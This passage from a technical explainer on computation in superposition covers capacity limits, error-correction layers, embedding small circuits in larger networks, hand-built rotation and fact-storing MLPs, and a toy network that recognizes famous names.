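For a million features, the bounds for storing and permuting them are close. By a standard bound for random directions, 900 neurons can store them so that a threshold recovers any two active ones, while a square layer with 16-bit weights needs at least about 1,100 neurons to permute them. With 10¹² features, 1,800 neurons are enough for storage, but permuting them takes at least 1.5 million.

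### Why universal AND does not break the limit

The universal AND layer appears to contradict these limits. It makes all m(m−1)/2 ANDs readable with a width that grows only as a power of log m, but the limits require more than m neurons, up to a constant factor, for that many outputs.

The limit applies to a network that can be set to any task in a large family, whereas universal AND is a single task. The layer computes the AND of every pair, so its weights don't need to specify which pairs to compute, as the zero in the table shows. The random-weights theorem of Hänni and colleagues is the clearest example, because the weights are drawn without reference to any list of ANDs.

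The readouts store the information about which AND goes where. Specifying the order of all 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 inputs takes 8.7 million bits. The width in the universal AND theorem doesn't count the readouts, which together hold more than enough bits to satisfy the limit.

Adler and Shavit explain the discrepancy slightly differently. They note that the original forum version of universal AND puts only the neurons in superposition and gives each input and output its own coordinate. For the outputs, this is the same explanation. Their limit on bits holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition, and only the step from bits to neurons requires square layers. If each output has its own coordinate, the readout matrix has m′ rows and n columns, so it can hold enough bits even when n is small. The inputs matter less because universal AND needs far fewer than m neurons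 even when its inputs are superposed.

Universal AND is only approximate, but that does not explain the discrepancy either. Shi and colleagues point out that applying a threshold makes a readout exact if its error is always below 1/2.

A layer can therefore make far more functions readable than the next layer can use. If the next layer also has n neurons, its n² weights can select and arrange only about n²/log n of the available ANDs. The construction for superposed inputs in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* reaches a similar figure, about one AND per weight. Hänni and colleagues describe the information-theoretic limit as about d² features for a layer of width d.

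### What the limit implies for pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights from a network, quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. All three reduce the number of bits that describe the network, so Adler and Shavit conclude that none can continue indefinitely without losing accuracy. For example, a square layer of 10,000 neurons with 16-bit weights holds 1.6 billion bits. If it permutes a million features, then for most permutations no method can compress it more than about 87-fold without introducing errors. For a pruned network, the bit count must include the positions of the remaining weights, since these also distinguish one network from another.

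The theorem holds only for most permutations, so it gives no lower bound for any particular function. Reversing the order of a million features is one of the 1,000,000! permutations, but a one-line rule describes it. A trained model computes one function, which may be regular enough to fit in a much smaller network.

Adler and Shavit answer that the limit applies to the whole set of functions an architecture could learn, rather than to the one function it learns in training. They sketch how the limit might extend to language models. Suppose we shuffle a training text of r words in many different ways and train a model on each version. If sufficiently different shuffles always produced models that differ on many inputs, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't prove that this happens, and it can't always happen. If the weights have too few bits to represent a different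 model for each shuffled text, some of those texts must produce the same model.

Shi and colleagues similarly caution that applying the limit to pruning or distillation would require showing that the model's task and the way its parameters are counted meet the assumptions of the proof. Engineers therefore can't use the result by itself to determine how far a particular language model can shrink. But it does suggest measuring a network's capacity by counting its weights rather than its neurons. Apollo Research reached the same view by a different route, finding that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total parameter count, not their number of neurons.

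## Errors that build up over several layers

Even if an AND layer receives clean inputs, every AND it outputs is slightly wrong, including those that should be zero, and the next layer picks up a small error from every feature it reads. If one of its neurons reads 100 features and each readout is off by 0.05 with a random sign, the errors add up to about 0.5, half of what an active feature contributes. Sparsity limits how many features are active, but it doesn't prevent this buildup because inactive features also contribute errors.

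Errors that grow by a constant factor per layer soon become larger than the signal. If each layer doubled them, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1/2 after six layers. Hänni and colleagues warn that errors can grow exponentially like this when AND layers are simply stacked. Their one-layer method for small logic circuits avoids the problem, but the layer roughly doubles in size with every level of the circuit, so the method can't replace depth.

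### Error-correction layers

Their remedy is an error-correction layer, which computes nothing new. It receives yes/no features in superposition and returns the same features with less interference. This is possible because the true values can only be 0 or 1, so the layer can round. For a width of d, with at most s features on, the design is as follows:

1. Give every feature a random set of about √(d/s) of the layer's d units, and a random sign, +1 or −1, for each unit in the set.
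2. Let each unit add up the readouts of all its features, multiplied by their signs.
3. Let each unit round its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.
4. To read a feature afterwards, multiply the outputs of its units by their signs and take the average.

The rounding function is a staircase made of ReLUs. The expression 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Two such steps above zero and two below it take eight ReLUs per unit. If a total should be 1 but is 1.2, the function outputs exactly 1. If the total is 1.4, the output is 1.2, so the function fully corrects only errors up to 1/3.

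The remaining errors come from active features whose sets of units overlap with those of other features. With 10,000 units and four active features, each feature has 50 units. The four active features occupy about 200 units, or 2% of the layer, so on average they overlap with one of the 50 units of any inactive feature. This causes an error of about 1/50 in the inactive feature's readout. In general, the remaining error is about √(s/d), regardless of the incoming error, as long as every unit rounds correctly. Each correction layer therefore brings the errors back to the same level, so they don't accumulate.

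Hänni and colleagues follow each AND layer, which computes one level of the logic circuit, with an error-correction layer that reduces the error in its output, so a circuit with L levels takes 2L layers. If each level has m values and at most s of them are on at once, a width of Õ(m^(2/3)s²) is enough, and L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The theorem allows the network to fail on a fraction of inputs that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. The limit of s applies at every level, not only at the input. This excludes circuits that compute NOT x for each of many sparse features, because nearly all of those outputs would be on at once.

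The exponent 2/3 follows from how much noise a rounding unit can take. Leaving out s and logarithms, each readout is off by about 1/√d after an AND layer. Each feature occupies √d of the d units, so a unit reads about m/√d features. Errors with random signs add up in proportion to the square root of their number, which puts the unit's total off by about

(1/√d) · √(m/√d) = √m / d^(3/4).

Rounding works only while the error stays well below 1/3, so the width d must grow at least as fast as m^(2/3). With s included, the AND layer's error is s/√d, and the error-correction theorem allows an error of d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)s^(1/4)). Together these require a width of m^(2/3)s^(5/3), though the theorem's stated width is the larger m^(2/3)s².

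The constants matter at realistic sizes. For 10,000 units, d^(3/2) is a million, but the units contain 80,000 ReLUs, so the layer has more features than ReLUs only above 80,000 features. At 80,000 features, each unit reads about 800 of them. If each readout is off by 0.01, the units' totals are typically off by 0.28, and about a quarter of them exceed the tolerance of 1/3. The construction therefore has no advantage at this width, only in wider layers.

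Rounding also requires features to have known, well-separated values. A feature that can take any value between 0 and 1 has no fixed values to round to, so this method doesn't extend to continuous quantities. It is an open question whether trained networks use anything similar. Hänni and colleagues see plateaus in the activations of the language model GPT-2 as weak evidence that they do, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list the search for such layers in deeper trained networks as future work.

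### Many small networks inside a large one

In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, working at Apollo Research, extended computation in superposition from logic gates to whole networks. They considered T small networks with unrelated tasks, at most z of them active on any one input, and asked how large a single network must be to perform all their tasks. They claimed that if each small network has n parameters, the large one needs Õ(zTn) parameters. Each small network's state gets its own random subspace of the large network's state. The large network represents each small neuron with several of its own neurons, about as many as the logarithm of its width, and their average gives the small neuron's value.

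The calculation was right for one layer but not for several. It counted the interference from the z active networks and assumed the inactive ones added none. After one layer, the inactive networks' activations are no longer exactly zero, because some of the active networks' signal has leaked into them. The next layer then applies the weights of all T networks to the leaked signal. With the original embedding, the resulting noise grows too fast from layer to layer. In June 2025, Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq published a repaired construction that kept the broad conclusion that capacity depends on the number of parameters.

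In the repaired version, the large network has D neurons in each layer and each small network, or circuit, has d. (Here d is no longer the width of the large layer.) Without superposition, the large network could hold D/d circuits. The construction divides the D neurons into d groups and puts the first neuron of every circuit into the first group, the second neuron of every circuit into the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which are often on together, therefore never share a neuron of the large network.

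Within a group, each circuit gets a set of S neurons that all compute the same value, and any two circuits share at most one neuron. For example, nine neurons numbered 1 to 9 can form a square with three rows. The rows, the columns and the wrap-around diagonals give twelve sets of three, including {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 7}, {1, 5, 9} and {1, 6, 8}, and no two sets share more than one neuron. If the circuit with neurons 1, 2 and 3 outputs 1, the circuit with neurons 1, 4 and 7 reads 1/3 when it should read 0. If they shared two neurons, it would read 2/3. Twelve sets is the maximum because nine neurons form 36 pairs, each set contains three pairs, and no pair can appear in two sets.

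To compute the next layer, the network averages each circuit's S copies, applies that circuit's own weights, and writes the results to the circuit's neurons in the next layer. A single weight matrix, the sum of all the circuits' contributions, does this for every circuit at once. The assignment of neurons to circuits has to change from layer to layer, because if the same circuits shared neurons in every layer, their errors would be correlated and grow much larger. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this problem only when they programmed the construction.

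Finally, inactive circuits must tolerate noise. When a circuit is off, the inputs to its ReLUs must stay at or below zero despite small errors in its values, so that its outputs in the next layer are still zero. A neuron used only by inactive circuits then receives no positive contributions and stays off, so noise can pass only through neurons that belong to at least one active circuit. A circuit needs negative biases for this, but the construction as written has none. Linsefors and Bushnaq leave this mismatch and other practical details aside, and Linsefors later dealt with such details in a hand-coded network that performs rotations.

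### Why the second layer is the difficult one

The error in a circuit's values has three parts. One is overlap, where the correct outputs of active circuits leak into other circuits that share neurons with them. This error is small because only z circuits are active, and it is about √(zd/D) when the signal has size 1.

Another part of the error arises when interference wrongly switches a ReLU on or off, but this adds nothing to the estimate. If a neuron is on when it should be off, the negative total that should have kept it off cancels part of the interference. If it is off when it should be on, the interference doesn't get through, and the estimate already includes it as if it did.

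The largest part of the error is propagation, the noise that a layer receives from the previous layer. An active circuit leaks into many inactive ones. In the next layer, the weights of those inactive circuits act on the leaked signal and send the results to their own neurons. Some of these neurons also belong to active circuits and are on, so the noise enters the active circuits. Each inactive circuit contributes little, but there are nearly T of them, compared with z active ones. The overlap error therefore grows by a factor of √(Td/D), to about √(zTd²/D²). This factor exceeds 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total (Td) than the large layer (D).

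Propagation can't occur in layer 1, because the designer places the inputs and can do so without error. From layer 2 on, each layer adds a similar amount of noise to the active circuits, while the noise in the inactive circuits stays at the level of the overlap error. The table shows these noise levels for 10,000 circuits of width 10 in a network of width 10,000, with three circuits active and constants ignored. If each circuit had dedicated neurons, the network would have room for 1,000 circuits. The last column shows what would happen if inactive circuits passed their noise on.

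| Layer | Error in active circuits | Error in inactive circuits | Error in active circuits if nothing blocks the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.7 |

Blocking the noise makes no difference at layer 2, but in later layers it makes the error grow with the square root of the depth instead of multiplying by about 3.2 at every layer. Experiments on networks with a single computing layer therefore can't show how a trained network would handle this buildup, because it doesn't occur in them. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of these small models to imitate a later layer.

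### How many circuits fit

The table shows typical errors, but a network that must work on every input also has to tolerate the worst errors. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) reports that a layer can have an expected fraction of wrong gates below 10^(−21) and still fail on most inputs. This can happen because the expected fraction doesn't depend on the number of gates, while the chance that at least one gate is wrong rises with every gate added.

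For the circuits, Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate the worst case by treating the errors as draws from a normal distribution. The number of ways to choose z active circuits from T grows roughly as T^z, and the largest of that many draws exceeds the typical error by a factor of about √(z·log T). The quantity that has to stay small is then √(z²·log(T)·T·d²/D²), which gives a limit of

T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

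up to logarithmic factors. For D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 3, this is 10⁸/900, or about 111,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 for dedicated neurons. Each layer of the large network has 10⁸ weights and each layer of a circuit has 100, so the circuits' weights add up to a ninth of the large network's. If the layer only had to store the circuits' values, their formula for storage would allow about 10¹⁷ circuits.

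The logarithm removes much of the advantage at this size. With log T included, the worst-case error reaches the size of the signal at about 12,000 circuits rather than 111,000. Counting the shared neurons gives a similar limit. Each group has D/d = 1,000 neurons, which form 499,500 pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair, so with 111,000 circuits, each can have at most three copies of a neuron. An inactive circuit that shared one copy with each of the three active circuits would then read 3/3 = 1, the same as a true signal. With ten copies it would read at most 0.3, but there would be room for only 11,100 circuits. That is still eleven times as many as dedicated neurons allow, although a real design would need to use somewhat fewer.

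### Why each circuit should use few neurons

With ten copies of each neuron, a circuit in this example occupies 100 of the 10,000 neurons, and three active circuits occupy about 3% of the layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq expect active circuits to occupy a similarly small share of any network that computes in superposition over several layers. The neurons of an active circuit must let its signal through, and the same connections also let noise through. If each circuit used a large share of the layer, a few active circuits would let noise from all the inactive ones into most of it.

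A network could suppress noise even with many neurons on at once. A single ReLU is insensitive to noise when it is off, but a pair of ReLUs can also be insensitive when both are on. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and above 1, where both are on and small changes in x cancel out. Counting how many neurons are on is therefore a poor test of the prediction.

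Linsefors has some preliminary experimental support. When she trained small models with one computing layer, the circuits were confined to few neurons only if she added noise to the inputs. She calls the work unfinished, and her training loss allowed two circuits to use exactly the same neurons, which she doesn't count as computation in superposition. The argument also covers only plain layers of neurons. Other parts of a language model, such as the normalization of activations, might remove noise differently, but she and Bushnaq have not investigated this.

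This is compatible with Hänni and colleagues' seemingly opposite prediction that networks relying heavily on superposition should have few sparse features confined to one or a few neurons. In their correction layer, with 10,000 units and four features on, each feature occupies 50 units, which is many more than a few but only 0.5% of the layer.

### The special case of one active circuit

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Alex Gibson, 2025) gives a construction that eliminates errors, assuming that exactly one circuit is active on each input. The name comes from ping-pong buffers, a programming technique in which a program reads from one block of memory while writing to another, then swaps them. Gibson divides the layer's width into contiguous blocks of memory and supplies the input vector together with one-hot codes, which are lists with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere.

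Even with only one active circuit, Linsefors and Bushnaq's embedding would have errors, because that circuit would leak into inactive ones and the leak would return one layer later. For the 10,000 circuits in the table, the estimated error at layer 2 would fall only from 0.17 to 0.10. Gibson's result shows that carefully controlling where signals go can work better than spreading circuits out and relying on the noise to average out. But one active circuit is the easiest case, since the network never has to keep two signals apart. Gibson acknowledges that the construction doesn't carry over directly to several active circuits, but thinks its way of limiting errors could be useful there.

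### Why one method reaches d^(3/2) and another nearly d²

Let d again be the width of the whole layer. The alternating layers of Hänni and colleagues handle about d^(3/2) features, while the construction of Adler and Shavit handles about d²/log²d. Although both compute with yes/no features over several layers, Borobia and colleagues trace the gap to the form in which each network passes its results from one stage to the next.

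Hänni and colleagues require every feature to have a linear readout with a small error at every stage. When the number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the leakage formula of Borobia and colleagues implies that some readout must have an error of at least about 1/√d. The AND layer's error is already this small, up to logarithmic factors, so a better AND layer wouldn't help. The correction layer tolerates errors of up to about d^(1/4)/√m, and setting this equal to 1/√d gives m = d^(3/2).

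Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, which removes any error below 1/2, so they don't need the errors to be small. The lower bound still holds for the values before the threshold. Borobia and colleagues measured the difference using random directions for 65,536 features in 256 dimensions. With two features on, a threshold at 1/2 recovered all 65,536 values correctly in at least 95% of trials, while the linear readouts had a typical error of 0.088.

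The exponent changes with the length of the codewords. Suppose there are m features, of which s are on, and each feature's codeword contains k of the d neurons. The typical error in the readout of an inactive feature is about √(s/d) for any k, because a longer codeword shares more neurons with active ones but each shared neuron adds only 1/k to the readout. However, a neuron in the next layer must read about mk/d features, so longer codewords make it add up more of these errors. The noise in its total is about √(msk)/d, which stays below a fixed threshold only if m is below about d²/(sk).

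This gives d^(3/2) with codewords of √d neurons, as in the correction layer when s is small, and d² up to a logarithmic factor with codewords of log m neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's construction. Hänni and colleagues can't simply shorten their codewords, because one accidentally shared neuron shifts a readout by 1/k, where k is the number of neurons in a codeword. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the shift is 0.01 for a codeword of 100 neurons and 0.07 for one of 14. A method that needs a small error in every readout has to avoid such shifts, but a threshold can remove them after they occur.

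The embedding of small networks is one of the thresholding methods. It uses only a few copies of each neuron, and in its inactive circuits the flat part of the ReLU cuts off noise at every layer. Its limit of D²/(z²d²) is also quadratic in D, the width of the large network.

Borobia and colleagues describe d^(3/2) as what one particular recipe guarantees, which leaves open whether other networks can do better. Adler and Shavit's construction falls a factor of log d below their upper limit, and nobody has closed that gap. The difference between the two exponents matters less at moderate widths than it seems. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constants, d²/log²d exceeds d^(3/2) only in layers with more than 65,536 neurons. This comparison favors Hänni and colleagues because it leaves out their logarithmic factors.

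## Building such networks by hand and what it costs

Anyone who builds an actual layer has to pay for the constants and powers of log m that the theorems leave out.

### Where sharing starts to save neurons

For universal AND with separate inputs, Hänni and colleagues derive a width of log⁸m/ε², up to a constant factor. Setting that constant to 1 and using natural logarithms roughly estimates when the shared layer becomes smaller than the dedicated-neuron solution.

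| Inputs | Dedicated neurons | Shared neurons, ε = 1 | Shared neurons, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.2 million | 518 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 52 million | 5.2 billion |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 309 million | 31 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 1.3 billion | 133 billion |

At 1,000 inputs, the shared layer is ten times as large as one with a neuron for every pair, even if its readouts may be off by 1, which is too much to tell yes from no. With that error, the two layers are the same size near 10,000 inputs. With an error of 0.1, they are the same size near 390,000 inputs, where each needs about 75 billion neurons. These figures only illustrate the formula, since a different constant would change them.

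Much of the excess comes from the proof rather than the wiring. Counting the neurons that two or three inputs share gives a tighter estimate of s²·log⁴m/ε². With this estimate, the break-even point is near 2,600 inputs when three inputs are on (s = 3) and an error of 0.1 is allowed (ε = 0.1).

Random weights do better still. With exactly three inputs on, their typical readout error is about 7.3/√d in a layer of d neurons. With a thousand inputs, there are about 8 × 10¹³ ways to choose a pair to read and three active inputs. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of that many is about eight times the typical one. Keeping the largest error below 0.1 then takes about 340,000 neurons, compared with 499,500 if each pair has its own neuron, and the break-even point falls to about 800 inputs. But the theorems don't guarantee a saving at this size.

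### A network of rotations

Design effort is harder to measure, but Bushnaq and Mendel's construction for embedding small networks in a large one gives some indication of it. The construction had already needed one repair. In December 2025, Linsefors tested the repaired version by writing out the weights of a working network, and had to change it again.

The small circuits in her test rotate vectors. Each circuit receives a two-dimensional vector of length at most 1 and turns it by its own fixed angle at each of five layers. Plain rotations don't work, because the embedding requires an inactive circuit to turn small inputs into exactly zero, and a rotation passes a small leaked vector on at full length. Linsefors therefore made each rotation conditional on an on-indicator, a value α that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't. If r is a coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit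 computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, the ReLU receives r + 1, which is never negative, and subtracting 1 gives r. When α is 0, the ReLU receives r − 1, which is never positive, so the output is 0 even if r is a leaked coordinate of 0.2.

The on-indicator has to survive from layer to layer as well. A single neuron that computes ReLU(2α − 1) maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it doubles any error in an active circuit. An indicator that should be 1 but reads 0.95 would become 0.9, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Two neurons avoid this by forming a step:

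ReLU(2α − 1/2) − ReLU(2α − 3/2).

The result is exactly 0 for any α up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for any α of 3/4 or more, so the step removes errors of up to 1/4. Each circuit uses four neurons per layer, two for its vector and two for a yes/no indicator. A network meant only for rotations could use fewer resources by storing the indicators once and copying them forward. Linsefors kept the four-neuron design to test a general method, in which later layers might themselves have to compute which circuits are on.

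### How many copies each neuron gets

The large network has 1,000 neurons per layer, in four groups of 250. It would have room for 250 circuits if each had its own neurons, but Linsefors embedded 557. Each neuron in a circuit has six copies in the large network, and no two circuits share more than one neuron within a group.

When one circuit is active, an inactive circuit that shares a neuron with it has an on-indicator of 1/6, which the step removes. When two circuits are active, an inactive circuit that shares a different neuron with each has an on-indicator of 1/3, and part of that false signal gets through. On a typical input with two active circuits, this happens to about ten of the 555 inactive ones.

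Nine copies would bring the 1/3 down to 2/9, which the step could remove. A group of 250 neurons contains 31,125 pairs, and a set of nine uses up 36 of them, so there are enough pairs for at most 864 circuits with nine copies each. But Linsefors's procedure for choosing the sets, which relies on prime numbers, provides at most 557 sets of six. She thinks a cleverer allocation could help a little, and expects the limit to matter less in wider networks.

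### What the general mathematics had left out

The earlier error estimate assumed that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, so their interference tends to cancel. The rotation circuits violate this assumption because they all contain the same step function, and interference from identical weights adds up. Linsefors dealt with this by splitting each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. The deviations go into the network as before, but the averages go in through a separate matrix. This matrix puts small negative weights between neurons that no circuit connects, which makes the interference between circuits average out to zero.

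The earlier construction also had no rule for biases. In the new one, all 250 neurons in a group have the same bias. Circuits with different biases have to be rescaled first, and if the signs of their biases differ, each circuit may need up to twice as many neurons.

An active circuit must also not magnify errors relative to its signal, a requirement that had previously been missing. If it does, even a tiny error will eventually swamp the result in a deep enough circuit. The step function meets this requirement for the on-indicator, and a rotation meets it because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

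### How accurate the rotations are

The network works for a few layers. An error of 1 in a rotated vector is the natural baseline, because always outputting zero gives the same error. With one circuit active, the average error stays below this baseline for four of the five rotations. With two or three active, it stays below for three. The worst-case error reaches the baseline sooner. All 557 circuits stay below it for two rotations when one circuit is active, but for only one rotation when two are active. With three active, at least one circuit fails to stay below it at the first rotation.

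The theory predicts that the squared error grows steadily with depth. For one active circuit, its formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations, but the measured error had reached the baseline by then. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. When noise does switch one on, that neuron passes on more noise, which switches on more neurons. Linsefors calls this a seizure, and it appears to start in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

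Dedicated neurons would rotate 250 of the vectors perfectly and ignore the other 307. Their mean squared error would be 0.55 at every depth when one randomly chosen circuit is active. The shared network is more accurate in the early layers but less accurate by the fifth, so the better design depends on how many rotations the task requires.

Linsefors found that the method works well as long as T(d/D)² stays below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d the width of each and D the width of the large network. For her network, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that dedicated neurons can hold. The theoretical limit of D²/d², ignoring constants and logarithms, would be 62,500. If the same threshold holds for wider networks, one with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 for dedicated neurons. The method may therefore hold more circuits than dedicated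 neurons only in networks larger than those she could run on her laptop.

### Storing facts by formula

The rotation network has no trained counterpart for comparison, but hand-built fact storage does, because either training or explicit formulas can set the weights of the same kind of layer. Language models appear to store many of their facts in MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the layers of neurons that alternate with attention layers, which move information between words. A fact links a key such as "France" to a value such as "Paris", and both are vectors. The MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value.

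The layer receives only one key at a time, so its input is as sparse as possible. A layer that can store any set of F facts with F possible values needs on the order of F log F bits of weights, by the same kind of counting argument that Adler and Shavit use. Trained language models achieve this rate, but it remains open how large the constant factor is for a hand-built construction that also achieves it.

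Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, applies a nonlinear function to one of them to get the gate, and multiplies the gate by the other sum. In their simplest example, each key has a 1 in one position, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. The gate of neuron i is the ReLU of coordinate i, so only the neuron at the position of the 1 has a nonzero gate. Its other sum multiplies the −1 by the weight at that position, which is set to the negative of the number stored for the key. For example, if the first neuron's weights for this sum are (0, −5, −8), it returns 5 for the key (1, −1, 0) and 8 for the key (1, 0, −1). A thousand such neurons store an arbitrary number for each of 999,000 keys.

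For general keys and values, the method has four steps:

1. For each value, find the output direction that best separates it from all other values.
2. Multiply each direction by a random matrix to compress it into m numbers, where m is proportional to the logarithm of the number of values.
3. For each of the m numbers, take a block of gated neurons with random gates, and solve a system of linear equations for the other weights, so that the block returns the right number for every key.
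4. Multiply the m numbers by the same random matrix in the other direction, which gives an output close enough to the chosen direction to pick out the right value.

The best output for a value sometimes differs from the value itself. If two values point in the same direction and have lengths 1 and 2, any output in that direction scores higher with the longer one. An output of length 1 in the opposite direction scores −1 with the shorter value and −2 with the longer one, so the shorter value has the higher score.

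Each block uses about two parameters per fact, so the whole layer uses on the order of F log F parameters, which is the optimal rate. The constant factor grows if the values are close together, because telling them apart then requires more compressed dimensions.

In experiments, this construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier one by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues, but about 20 times more than layers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The proven bounds suggest a much larger improvement over the earlier construction, by a factor of log¹¹F, which is 3.5 trillion for a million facts using natural logarithms. Powers of a logarithm in a proof can be a very poor guide to real sizes, which is another reason to be cautious about the log⁸m of universal AND.

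Dugan and colleagues also replaced parts of their construction with trained versions. Training the blocks that map keys to compressed numbers roughly tripled the number of facts the layer could store, training the compression and decompression raised it about fourfold, and training both raised it about eightfold. The original construction needed about 20 times as many parameters as a layer trained by ordinary gradient descent, and training both parts reduced this to about 4 times. Most of the excess therefore comes from setting the weights by formula, and the rest probably comes from making the layer compress its outputs and expand them again.

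*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler recipe with no equations to solve. Each neuron multiplies two randomly weighted sums of the input. To store each fact, the recipe multiplies the neurons' outputs for its key by its value vector and adds the result to the output weights. (Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together.) Given a key, the layer returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by roughly the square of the overlap between its own key and the given key. Random keys of length 1 in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so a wrong value gets a weight of about 0.01 and the right one a weight of about 1.

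There are many wrong values, and their contributions add up. With m neurons and d dimensions, the right value beats every other by at least

1 − C·√(F log F/(md)),

where C is a constant. The layer has about md parameters, up to a constant factor, so they have to grow as F log F. This rate is optimal for the number of parameters. At limited precision, the construction uses more bits than necessary by a further logarithmic factor.

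A more elaborate version chooses each weight matrix by least squares instead of drawing it at random. It needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent to store the same number of facts. The construction by Nichani and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as this version, or roughly 60 to 1,000 times as many as the trained layer.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that practically any gated layer, including a trained one, can be written as a Hebbian memory of its own outputs, once a linear transformation has removed the correlations between its neurons. The smaller size of trained layers could therefore come entirely from better input weights and better choices of what to output for each key, without a different kind of mechanism.

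Inside a Transformer, the architecture of current language models, the gap shrinks further, with hand-built layers needing at most 3 times as many parameters as trained ones. The attention layer produces a slightly wrong key, so the right value has to score clearly higher than the others. Garcia and colleagues found that a trained layer can store every fact in isolation and still fail in a Transformer because its margins are too thin. Trained layers thus seem more efficient partly because they pack facts too tightly for a noisy input to retrieve them.

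Constructed layers are large but easy to replace. Garcia and colleagues changed up to 10% of a small Transformer's facts by constructing a new layer and swapping it in, with no further training. The edits' score for changing the intended facts and leaving the others alone stayed above 0.98 out of 1.

### A challenge to match training

LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup*, an index of forum posts on computation in superposition, lists a July 2026 challenge from Linsefors and Bushnaq to hand-code weights that memorize sequences. One layer of ordinary ReLU neurons must map pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) to random labels, using fewer neurons than there are possible tokens.

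Linsefors's own solution gives each label a set of neurons and chooses the input weights so that all those neurons are silent whenever that label is correct. Silent neurons output exactly zero, so the readout can check for complete silence regardless of how strongly the neurons would otherwise respond. At 90% accuracy, this layer stores 9.7 times fewer facts than a trained layer of the same size. If only the input weights are hand-coded and training sets the output weights, the factor falls to 3.5. The trained layers seem instead to identify a label by which neurons are active.

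Soon afterwards, Bushnaq reported that AI agents working on the challenge had found hand-coded weights that seemed to perform about as well as trained ones, and sometimes a little better. If so, the tenfold gap came from Linsefors's design, not from a limit on what hand-coded weights can do. Bushnaq then asked the agents for solutions that also look like trained weights, since the purpose of the challenge is to learn how trained models store facts.

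Linsefors and Bushnaq already had a very compact solution for layers with one more neuron than there are tokens. It stores a label for every possible pair of tokens. The first token turns off every neuron except one assigned to it, and the second sets that neuron's output to the label's number. The extra neuron is always on and lets the readout distinguish the numbers. They doubt that training would ever find this solution.

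Hand-designed weights can come close to the performance of trained ones when the designer has a trained network as a guide. In the 100-ReLU task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced trained weights with binary codes they designed, and the resulting loss was 1.1 to 1.2 times the trained network's.

### Two ways to recognize eight famous names

In 2026, two researchers built a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is one of eight first names and one of eight last names, and it must determine whether they form the name of one of eight famous athletes. Comparing a weighted sum of the inputs to a threshold can't do this, because the scores of Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning add up to the same total as those of Babe Manning and Peyton Ruth. The two famous pairs therefore can't both score above the threshold while the two false pairs score below it.

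Eight neurons, one for each athlete, would solve the task, but the hand-built network uses six. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on the first and last names of four athletes and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both names in the input are among those names and 0 otherwise. Each athlete belongs to three of the six neurons. For example, Babe Ruth belongs to neurons 1, 2 and 3, Peyton Manning to 1, 3 and 5, and Michael Jordan to 4, 5 and 6. The network outputs "famous" if the neurons' outputs sum to more than 2.5.

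| Input | Neurons that fire | Votes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 | not famous |
| Peyton Jordan | 5 | 1 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | 0 | not famous |

The assignment gives each athlete a three-digit binary number. For each digit, one neuron takes input from the athletes with a 1 and another from those with a 0. A first and last name get one vote for each digit on which their numbers match. Every athlete has a different number, so a false pair gets at most two votes.

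Doubling the number of athletes adds one digit and therefore two neurons. Four athletes take four neurons, which saves nothing, but 64 take only 12, and about a million would take 40. The wiring resembles that of universal AND, except that the subsets are chosen carefully instead of randomly. The network also has to compute only one property of the input, while universal AND makes the AND of every pair readable.

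When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the same names, it only partly learned this solution. A couple of neurons provided evidence for famous pairs, as in the hand-built design. Others worked in pairs to provide evidence against false names, a method the researchers hadn't thought of.

In this method, each first name gets a different number and the matching last name gets its negative. For example, Babe is +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton is +2 and Manning −2, and Michael is +3 and Jordan −3. The two numbers add up to zero only for a famous pair. Peyton Ruth gives 2 − 1 = 1, and Babe Manning gives 1 − 2 = −1. If x is the sum, one neuron computes ReLU(x) and the other computes ReLU(−x), and the network outputs "not famous" if either result is positive.

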